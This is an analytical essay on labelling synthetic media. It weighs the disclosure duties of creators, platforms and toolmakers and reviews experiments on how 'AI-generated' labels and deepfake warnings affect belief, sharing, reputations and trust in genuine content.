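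**The platform** cannot examine every upload as a newspaper editor would, but it decides what appears beside each clip and often receives the toolmaker's mark with the file. A platform that reads the mark and shows the clip without a label is knowingly letting its viewers be misled. In tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the four platforms labelled only 61% of uploads that carried standard marks, and they commonly stripped the marks afterwards, which deprives anyone who later copies the clip of that information. When there is no mark, the platform's duty is weaker; the framework expects disclosure only if the distributor is confident that the item is synthetic. Disclosure by platforms matters even more in the EU, where people who post in a purely personal capacity have no legal duty to disclose deepfakes.

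Toolmakers usually have no contact with viewers, but platforms can only read marks that toolmakers have added. TikTok told Partnership on AI that its labelling would benefit greatly if more toolmakers added them. At a minimum, toolmakers owe it to audiences to make it possible for others to disclose that media is synthetic.

One party's failure to disclose does not excuse the others. Someone who posts fake footage of a coup is still responsible for labelling it if the generator did not mark it, and a platform that finds a mark is still responsible for telling viewers if the poster added no label. *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023), by the human rights organisation WITNESS, similarly holds that creators cannot be the only ones accountable and that audiences cannot be expected to recognise synthetic media without adequate signals.

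### What counts as adequate disclosure

A person can disclose that a video is synthetic and still deceive viewers, for instance by putting the notice where few will see it. In *On Content Creators' Duty to Disclose AI Generated Content*, Chan holds that arguments for disclosure based on existing regulation or on the risks of saying nothing are both incomplete without an account of how creators should disclose.

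Disclosure should correct whatever false impression the item would otherwise give. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, interviewed 23 people who work on synthetic media in industry, news organisations, civil society and government. One participant from the media saw nothing inherently wrong with synthetic media and said, "What's wrong is misrepresentation." The same person enjoyed watching starship battles without believing in them. Thirteen of the 23 came from organisations that had taken part in Partnership on AI's work, so the interviews mainly show how people already involved in the subject think. But the remark agrees with the argument from deception, which implies that adequate disclosure must meet five conditions:

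1. It reaches the viewer before or with the content.
2. The viewer understands it.
3. It is accurate about what is synthetic.
4. It stays with the item when people share it again.
5. It does not mislead viewers about other items.

Experiments and audits are needed to show how often real labels meet these conditions, but for each condition it is easy to find disclosures that fail it.

A disclosure has to reach the viewer. A statement in a single frame of a video does not, because at 30 frames per second it is visible for only a thirtieth of a second. Partnership on AI counts such statements as indirect disclosure. A June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its web version. A correction can also come too late. One policymaker told Leibowicz that if it takes four days to verify a deepfake, the news has moved on and the fake has already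 achieved its goal.

The BBC met this condition in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous that used AI to disguise people's faces. The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption repeated it whenever an altered face appeared.

Adobe marks items that have Content Credentials with the letters "Cr", which someone who has never seen the symbol could take for a company logo. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), which draws on case studies from 18 organisations, concludes that disclosure will fail if users do not understand what it means. The 2023 framework sets a useful standard, that news organisations should label and explain synthetic items so clearly that no reasonable viewer could think they were genuine. Because this standard depends on what viewers come to believe, adding a label is not enough to meet it.

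Disclosure should be accurate about what AI did. Suppose a photographer uses AI to remove dust from a genuine picture of a flooded street, and a platform labels the picture "AI-generated". Viewers may then doubt a flood that really happened. The opposite mistake is to write "enhanced with AI" under a picture of a flood that never happened. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that people want to know which parts AI generated, who checked them and how.

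A specific description, such as "real photograph, dust removed with AI", would avoid both mistakes. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that a draft European code of practice encourages recording the type of change made to an item, which could help platforms write such descriptions.

A creator who writes "made with AI" in a TikTok caption has told her followers the truth, but the caption is not part of the video. If someone saves the clip and posts it on X, the new viewers get no disclosure. The European Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels remain when people share an item on the same platform, but this would not have helped people who saw the coup video after it had spread to another platform. A label inside the picture travels with the file, although someone can crop it out. The person who crops it out, rather than the maker who added it in good faith,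 wrongs the new viewers.

**Not misleading viewers about other items.** Labels on some items can make the others seem more trustworthy than they are. Suppose a feed has 100 lifelike clips, 30 of them synthetic, and the platform labels 10 of those 30. Of the 90 unlabelled clips, 20 are synthetic, or 22%, which is only slightly lower than the 30% share in the whole feed. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* warns that assuming unlabelled items are genuine, an inference called implied authenticity, may make people less careful when they most need to be critical.

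A poster who honestly labels her own clip is not to blame for this. The platform runs the labelling system, so it should tell viewers how many synthetic items the system is likely to miss. Partnership on AI also recommends telling viewers where genuine items came from. Fisher mentions labelling human content instead of synthetic content, but does not explore the idea. Either approach would help viewers only if people with genuine footage could easily show its origin. Otherwise, the bystander who filmed police in Lyon would find it even harder to be believed.

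## How labels affect belief in the content they mark

Suppose Doug's video of Ethel is labeled "AI-generated" and a voter notices the label. The voter may conclude that no camera filmed Ethel laughing with Frank. She may still suspect that Ethel enjoys that sort of joke, like Ethel a little less, and send the clip to a friend because it is startling. Researchers have measured all of these reactions, and labels affect some much more than others.

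Experiments usually measure one or more of five things: whether participants think the item is synthetic, whether they believe its claim, what they think of the person it shows, whether it changed their view of some policy, and whether they would share it. Only the first two concern whether Doug has deceived the voter. The third matters most to Ethel, and the fifth to whoever sees the clip next. Headline claims that labels "work" or "fail" are usually based on one or two of these measures.

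### Process labels and harm labels

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared process labels ("AI-generated") with harm labels ("could mislead people") in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The team used 14 such pictures in October 2023 and 29 that December. Some saw the post alone, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the picture. Participants first rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated, distracting task, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

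Across all the labels, belief in the claim fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, where a standard deviation measures the usual spread of people's answers. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.21 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile. The effect was modest and varied with the labels' wording.

| Experiment | Wording of the label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
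|---|---|---|
| First | Generated using artificial intelligence | −0.14 |
| First | Reviewed by fact-checkers and marked false | −0.23 |
| First | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| Second | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| Second | Generated using artificial intelligence, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

The second experiment varied the process and harm messages separately, so it allows a fairer comparison than the table's first and last rows, which come from different experiments. Telling people that AI had generated the picture lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and telling them that the picture could mislead lowered it by 0.14. The process message therefore lowered belief about as much as the harm message, although the table seems to show that harm wording accounts for most of the effect. Using both lowered belief furthest, but neither increased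 the other's effect.

Labels had less effect on people's intentions. Across all labels, willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The plain "AI-generated" label lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.07, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing and liking. People share things for reasons other than believing them, so a viewer may accept that a picture is synthetic and still share it. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the small effect on sharing is a weakness only if the label is meant to slow the spread of falsehoods. A platform that only wants to tell users how a picture was made might be glad that sharing hardly changed.

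Participants also read more into the labels than they stated. They rated the "AI-generated" labels as the most helpful for understanding how the content was made, but on average they thought every label, including these, helped at least somewhat in judging whether the content was true. This inference helped them in the experiments because every post was misleading. On a real platform, labels about how content was made also appear on accurate items, where the same inference would mislead viewers.

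### Does it matter who supplies the label?

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested labels from three sources on 1,018 Dutch adults in April 2025. They used Grok to create ten photorealistic pictures for invented posts about climate change and immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees pitching tents in a public park. Participants saw a post with a "Made with AI" label, a fact-checkers' label, a community note (a correction that platform users write and attach), or no label.

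All three labels also stated that AI had created the photo and that the claim was misleading, so the experiment compares sources and cannot show whether process or harm wording works better.

On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. All three labels lowered agreement, but the differences are too small to rule out chance, and the researchers conclude that the labels had little effect. That is probably a little too pessimistic. The reductions were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, about what the American experiment found for the "AI-generated" label alone, and only about 250 people saw each version, which is too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The results are less consistent with the 0.34 standard deviations that the American team found for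 its combined label.

The one clear effect was on the posts about immigration, where community notes lowered agreement with the claim from 3.31 to 2.56 and worked best on participants with strong anti-immigrant views. Community notes also lowered the picture's credibility more among people who distrusted fact-checkers. This is surprising, because a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues found that corrections usually work better when they fit what people already think. A note from fellow users may seem less like a lecture. But the finding comes from about 130 people per version and only one of two topics, so it needs to be replicated before a platform bases a policy on it.

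### A warning before a fake confession

Viewers can overlook a banner, so these experiments may understate what a clear disclosure can do. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) gave viewers a warning that was hard to miss in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

In the first two, Americans watched a minute of footage in which John Carter, an invented local government official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers filmed one actor playing Carter, then used software to replace his face with another actor's, which gave them a genuine version and a deepfake with the same script. To learn what people would think of Carter without hearing the confession, they showed a control group the genuine version with the incriminating words covered by noise from a slot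 machine.

Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a generic warning to be aware that deepfake videos exist. A short explanation of the term followed both. Afterwards participants rated Carter's guilt from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", then explained their rating in their own words. The middle of the scale was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone without evidence.

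The third experiment took place in Britain in September 2024. Its video showed a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, appearing to confess to eating meat. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI, from a three-minute video of an actor telling an unrelated story. The table gives the share of participants who rated the person guilty and cited what the video showed as a reason.

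| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, generic warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (bribe) | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Second (bribe) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Third (eating meat) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

The specific warning cut reliance on the fake confession by 39 percentage points in the second experiment and 31 in the third. But about half of the warned participants still relied on it, compared with about a tenth of those who could not hear the confession.

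The difference between the generic and specific warnings is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the groups contained only 40 and 34 people. Their average ratings of Carter's guilt, on a scale from −3 to 3, were 0.73 and 0.62, which was not a statistically significant difference. Without a warning, the average was 2.14. Both warnings lowered belief in Carter's guilt, but only the specific one made participants more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they may make people cynical about video in general.

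Even an explicit warning did not convince everyone that the video was fake. After reading it, 69% of participants accepted this in the first experiment, 82% in the second and 60% in the third. Of the 52 who accepted it in the first experiment, 32 mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual flaws, and 22 mentioned the warning. Many people seem to treat a warning as a prompt to examine the video themselves, which is not a reliable way to spot a deepfake.

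The most striking result concerns the people who accepted that the video was fake. Of these, 53.8% in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. (The figure for the second experiment includes people who had read either warning.)

Some of this may be more reasonable than it sounds, because the researchers counted "maybe yes" as accepting that the video was fake. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 75% chance that the video is fake. She would be certain of Carter's guilt if the confession were real, and would otherwise think there was a 40% chance that he was guilty. Overall, she should put the chance of his guilt at 55% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4), so "maybe yes" is a fair answer both to whether the video is fake and to whether Carter is guilty. This reasoning doesn't justify the answers of participants who were sure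 that the video was fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a further doubt about their own result. Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man on the basis of a video that was fake within the fiction. Film audiences hold a character responsible for a murder they know the actor did not commit, and some participants may have treated the confession in the same way, as the story's way of telling them what Carter had done. The researchers cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed confusion about the set-up. The caveat is serious because the confession was nearly all that participants knew about Carter, whereas a viewer who sees a flagged video of a real politician usually knows more about the person.

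### When the witness is unreliable too

In a follow-up published in August 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues gave participants a more detailed story. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, participants read about 400 words on an invented hit-and-run crash, including statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed to have seen Whittaker at the wheel. The control group read only the description.

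Half of those who saw the video first read a warning that someone had flagged it as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The warning combined process and harm wording and stayed on screen alone for at least five seconds. Warned participants thought Whittaker less likely to be guilty than unwarned ones did, but still more likely than the control group did. The partial effect therefore also appeared in much larger samples, although Clark and Lewandowsky worked on this study too and the scenario was again fictional.

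Spearing and colleagues wanted to know whether a warning works better when viewers already have reason to doubt the speaker. They first tried to make the witness less credible by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, since earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. But participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake. The researchers suggest that British listeners may hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is their own.

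The second experiment added a voiceover that introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Discrediting her made Whittaker seem less guilty, but it did not strengthen the warning. The warning accounted for about 6% of the variation in guilt ratings when the witness was a doctor and about 1% when she was a fraudster, presumably because viewers already doubted the fraudster. Even together, the warning and the bad character only halved the effect the video had with the respected doctor and no warning.

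Discrediting the speaker would also be a troubling remedy outside the laboratory, because the woman in a deepfake never said the words and calling her a fraud would wrong her again.

Psychologists call this persistence the continued influence effect. It predates deepfakes, and the evidence for it includes a meta-analysis of studies of jurors whom judges had told to disregard inadmissible evidence. One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event and dislike gaps in it. Once the warning discredits the accusation against Whittaker, participants no longer know who was driving, so they may go back to the only name they have. If this is right, a correction that supplies the true explanation should work better than one that only removes the false one, as an "AI-generated" label does.

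### Damage to a reputation

A video can change a viewer's opinion of someone even when she does not believe it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments that Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

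In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration. Other participants saw genuine speeches. Some read advice about spotting fabricated news before the video, and others read a point-by-point fact-check after it. The researchers questioned everyone three times over a week.

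The two deepfakes fooled few people. Participants in both countries found them much less believable than the genuine speeches, probably because the words were so out of character, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and the advice about fabricated news had almost no effect. The videos changed opinions of Pelosi but did not increase support for the riot.

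Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, so a single fake released well before an election is less worrying than one released two days before it. American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, so a clip that keeps appearing in people's feeds might have a more lasting effect.

This experiment tested fact-checks, not labels. A fact-check contains more information than the words "AI-generated", so a label would probably not have done better. But Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, had more success with fact-checks in an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged reputations substantially, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage. One possible reason the two experiments differ is plausibility. Few people believed that Pelosi had praised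 the rioters, so a fact-check had hardly any false belief to correct. A bribe or an affair is easier to believe, so disproving it may do more to reduce the damage.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that giving people information about deepfakes only sometimes weakened the videos' effects, and then only somewhat. How much of the damage a correction can undo probably depends on how much of it came from viewers believing the video.

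### Arguments with an AI label

Text raises a different problem, because a written argument is not presented as a recording. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as paying student athletes or importing prescription drugs. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. One group saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, another saw a label attributing it to a human expert, and a third saw no label.

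The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made no detectable difference. Readers who saw it moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label, and the true difference could be up to about two points either way. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought that AI had written the message, so they had not simply overlooked or disbelieved it. The label also did not change how accurate participants judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it. Older participants, however, responded less well to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label.

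The result may not apply to a plain "AI-generated" label, because the word "expert" may have offset distrust that a plain label would have caused. The researchers also made sure the messages were factual and well argued, so the result provides little evidence about AI text that relies on emotional appeals or false claims.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a plainer label in a British experiment with 3,861 adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample is unusually good for this kind of research because the survey company drew people at random from a list of British addresses, whereas most online experiments use volunteers.

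The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's length, and slightly lowered interest in learning more about the policy. It did not change support for the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support reflects lasting political convictions, which a note about authorship is unlikely to change. In the American experiment, the label changed neither support nor perceived accuracy. The word "expert" may explain why the accuracy results differ.

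Earlier findings were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers an experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but rated its advice no lower and were just as willing to follow it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, cites studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments offset part of the loss.

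Labels may therefore sometimes weaken an argument, but the larger recent experiments suggest that any loss is small when the argument is sound and the reader has no strong reason to distrust the source. That is what we would hope to see if readers were judging the reasons. However, nothing in these results suggests that a label would help readers notice a bad argument.

### What "AI-generated" takes away

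A viewer who reads "AI-generated" learns only that no camera or microphone recorded the scene. This helps explain why these results look inconsistent when the question is whether labels work.

Someone can generate a video of a bribe just as easily when no bribe took place. So for a viewer who is sure that the video is synthetic, it carries no information, in Fallis's sense, about whether the bribe happened. Her belief should return to what it would have been had she never watched.

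Viewers' belief in a claim is seldom zero even without the video. A voter who already thought Ethel a racist will still think so after reading the label, but that doesn't mean the label failed. Measuring a label's effect therefore requires a control group that never sees the video. The confession experiments had one, and compared with that group, warned viewers were still far from what they would have believed without the video.

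A label on a picture also does not cover the caption. The posts in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues made their claims partly in words, and a false caption is still the poster's own statement after the picture has lost its value as evidence. Viewers may reasonably infer that someone who passes off a fake picture can't be trusted about the rest. This could explain why a process label lowered belief in the claims at all. It also fits the finding that, across all the labels in the second experiment, the credibility of the picture fell by 0.34 standard deviations while belief in the claim fell by 0.25.

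An argument doesn't depend on a camera recording, so labeling it as machine-written doesn't weaken its reasons. The label matters more when readers have to take the writer's word for something. That may be why the British label lowered perceived accuracy, which depends partly on trust in the source, but did not change support for the policy. By the same reasoning, labels ought to matter more for a machine-written eyewitness account than for a machine-written essay, because an account from someone who wasn't there has no value as testimony.

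A viewer's impression can remain after she corrects her belief, because it does not depend on her concluding that the event was real. She has seen Pelosi's face and heard something like Pelosi's voice praising a mob. Learning that it never happened does not make her forget the scene, and her feelings about Pelosi may take a few days to recover.

A label therefore does different things for the viewer and the person depicted. A viewer who notices the label and believes it is no longer deceived about where the clip came from, which was her main complaint. Ethel, the person depicted, may still lose votes. Clark and Lewandowsky warn that somebody could fake a rival's confession knowing it will do some damage even if a platform flags it at once, and they suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting such videos. Since labels did reduce false beliefs, their evidence more directly supports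 protecting Ethel than it supports a case against labels.

Suppose Doug adds a prominent label and wants people to read it, but posts the video because he expects it to make them think less of Ethel. He is no longer passing off a fake as a recording, so the argument from deception does not obviously apply. But Korsgaard objects to any attempt to steer people's reactions except by appealing to their reason, and Doug is clearly doing that if the clip still affects viewers after they learn it is worthless as evidence. On her view, the label would not make his use of the video acceptable.

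### Wording, prominence and detail

Labels cannot affect viewers who do not notice them. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, even though they were looking at a single post in a survey rather than scrolling through hundreds. Weikmann and colleagues cite research showing that labels on pictures have to be large and prominent for people to notice them. A full-screen notice that covers the picture until the viewer clicks would solve this, but platforms would probably not want one on every item made or edited with AI.

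Explicit wording also helps. In research on false news stories, a "rated false" label worked better than a general caution, and notes that gave context worked better than simple flags. Neither finding transfers easily to automatic labels that describe how content was made. Software can detect a watermark showing that a tool generated the picture, but somebody has to check the claim before a platform can call it false.

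Telling viewers why someone used AI can also change how they respond. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research by Li and Lu in which people reacted more favourably to a news organisation's generated images when it said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it cited costs or gave only a disclaimer. Even so, generated images lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. The privacy finding suggests that the BBC was wise to explain why it had altered faces in its documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, as well as disclosing that it had.

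*Unspectacular Feed* cites another study in which long disclosures about how a newsroom had used AI led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, although they said they preferred detail. A newsroom may regard this as a failure, but for readers it looks more like a success, since a careful reader should use such information to check sources.

*Unspectacular Feed* presents a more informative label. Creators mark which parts of an image AI generated, explain how and why, and can attach the original picture. Viewers can blur the generated parts and look up how openly the creator has disclosed AI use before. In a test with posts about the war with Iran, 15 viewers used these records to judge whether to trust the person posting. Viewers who approved of the disclosure did not always trust what the image depicted. That is the right response,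 because a creator can be honest about generating a picture of an event that never happened.

Disclosing AI use can make people trust the person who discloses it less. The same paper cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Creators who expect this have another reason not to disclose, besides viewers valuing labelled work less. Rules that apply to everyone would at least stop creators from gaining an advantage by staying silent.

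The experiments do not show how labels perform over long use. Each participant saw one labelled item, answered questions within minutes, and indicated sharing by ticking a box. Wittenberg and colleagues expect that labels may have less effect in a real feed and that the effect may fade as people see more of them, and they call for studies on working platforms. Familiarity with AI may also weaken labels. Wang and colleagues had half their participants first read a short, neutral passage about generative AI and its growing use in news. Among those who read it, the label's effect on perceived accuracy was about 0.16 points smaller. The researchers suspect that the passage made AI seem more normal. If so, everyday use of AI could weaken labels in the same way on a much larger scale. People would then be less likely to doubt an accurate article because of its label. But labels may have reduced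 belief in the misleading pictures partly through the same suspicion of anything made by AI, so that benefit could shrink too.

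## How labels affect content that is genuine or unlabelled

Labelling Doug's video of Ethel may also change how people see the posts around it. In most label experiments so far, researchers marked misleading items and asked participants about those items. A real feed also contains genuine footage, accurate posts illustrated with AI pictures, and unlabelled fakes.

Researchers have found three side effects of labels and warnings, which need different remedies. A true claim can lose credibility when its text or picture carries an AI label. Unlabelled items can gain credibility because people take the missing label as a sign that they are authentic (implied authenticity). A general warning that deepfakes exist can make people doubt a genuine recording, even if nothing in the feed is labelled.

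### True claims with an AI label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, conducted in the United States in 2023, each participant saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones. Labelling headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the drop was about the same for true and false headlines.

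Participants did not take the label to mean "false". It lowered a headline's rating by 2.66 percentage points on average, whereas a "False" label lowered it by 9.33. But ratings of human-written headlines also fell, by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison group, when the researchers deliberately mislabelled them.

The second experiment, in the United States and Britain in 2024, helps explain the penalty. The label had no detectable effect when participants first read that AI had only polished a journalist's article or had drafted it from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much when they read no explanation. Without an explanation, readers therefore seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI, which gives them a reason to doubt the article, so the problem is mostly that the label omits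 who checked the text.

Later experiments mostly confirm the penalty for true content and extend it to pictures. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that labelling AI-generated images lowered belief in political news posts, even when the claims were true, and made people less willing to share them.

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to pick out false claims among social media posts. Each person judged 24 posts, split equally among the four combinations of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and the last saw labels from a system that got a third of the posts wrong. Participants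 who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI pictures. These posts were somewhat artificial, because the team found too few accurate posts with AI pictures and rewrote the captions of false ones.

The evidence on false content is less consistent. Altay and Gilardi found that false headlines lost credibility, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that the share of correct answers on false claims with AI pictures rose slightly, from 82.1% to 84.9%. In China, by contrast, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang found that an AI label raised the credibility of false science posts and lowered that of true ones among their 433 participants, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026).

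The Chinese study's sample was fairly small, and the larger experiments found no such gain for false claims. If its result did hold generally, a bare AI label on science posts would do more harm than good. Lin and Zhang suggest adding a note that nobody has independently verified the information, which readers can only guess from "AI-generated" alone.

### Credibility gained by unlabelled content

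In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some false headlines as false made people more likely to believe unmarked false headlines. They called this the implied truth effect. AI labels could similarly make unlabelled items look authentic. Altay and Gilardi detected no change in how people rated unlabelled headlines, but researchers have found one in experiments with pictures.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each and asked whether the events pictured had really happened. Six posts had genuine news photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, each label lowered ratings of the labelled pictures by about 0.09. Ratings of the unlabelled pictures rose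 by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to show whether the two increases differ. The labels probably made people slightly more likely to believe real news photographs, which is a benefit, but they may also have made people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

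Some increase is also reasonable. Six of the twelve pictures were AI-made, and labelling three of them left nine unlabelled pictures, six of which were genuine. The chance that an unlabelled picture was genuine therefore rose from 50% to 67%, while participants' ratings rose by only about two points in a hundred. Participants did not know these proportions, but they hardly read too much into the missing labels. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which used a much larger sample, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

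Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, such as genuine photographs taken out of context. In the group with correct labels, a missing label accurately showed that AI had not made the picture. The participants' mistake was to infer that the caption was also true. The researchers also consider the explanation that labels direct people's attention to AI and make them forget older ways of deceiving.

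Across all the posts, participants accepted about 28% of the false claims whether or not they saw labels, because labels led them to believe fewer false claims with AI pictures but more with human-made ones. With labels, they also accepted slightly fewer true claims, 41% instead of 43%. The effects may be larger or smaller in a real feed, where nobody has asked viewers to look for falsehoods and AI pictures may be much less common.

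### General warnings and genuine recordings

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow report two American experiments from 2020. They tested a general warning, placed above a video, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the original recording and others a deepfake of it. The warning raised suspicion that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the genuine recording, so it did not help people tell the two apart.

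The second experiment used a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party. The researchers showed it to 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made participants 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he had ever supported access to abortion, leaving them less informed about him than those who saw the clip without a warning.

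These experiments probably show the effect near its strongest, because the warning was alarming and appeared directly above the video, and participants answered questions soon afterwards. Ternovski and colleagues caution against applying the result to every kind of information about deepfakes. For example, the generic warning that Clark and Lewandowsky tested did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake.

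A more precise warning still does little if people have to find the fake themselves. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told 365 people in Britain that at least one of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake, hardly more than the 20% expected if everyone had chosen one clip at random. Nearly half picked more than one clip, so they suspected at least one genuine recording.

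Excessive suspicion can harm people. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Suspicion also helps politicians who falsely call a genuine recording a deepfake.

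Warnings that make viewers doubt genuine video may harm some people more than others. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compares how deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people judge clips. Deaf participants rejected one in three genuine clips, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants together rejected significantly more of them than hearing participants did. They also started the study with a higher estimate of how much media is manipulated. The study did not test warnings, but people who rely on video interpreters or captioned medical appointments have more to lose if a warning makes them doubt a genuine video.

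*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws improved detection without making people doubt authentic images. Earlier training that pointed out flaws in synthetic faces had led participants to call more images synthetic, possibly because the training included no real images. Tips about specific flaws will need to be replaced often, since newer generators make fewer of the old mistakes.

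### What a missing label shows

How much viewers should trust an unlabelled post depends on the labelling system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed contains 1,000 realistic posts, 300 of them synthetic. The system labels 60% of the synthetic posts (180) and wrongly labels 2% of the genuine ones (14). Then 93% of the 194 labelled posts are synthetic, as are 120 (15%) of the 806 unlabelled ones.

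The general formula is:

P(synthetic given no label) = s(1 − c) ÷ [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − e)]

Here *s* is the share of posts that are synthetic, *c* (coverage) is the share of synthetic posts that are labelled, and *e* is the share of genuine posts that are labelled by mistake. The table changes one number at a time.

| Synthetic share | Coverage | Genuine posts wrongly labelled | Labelled post is synthetic | Unlabelled post is synthetic |
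|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 2% | 93% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 61% | 2% |

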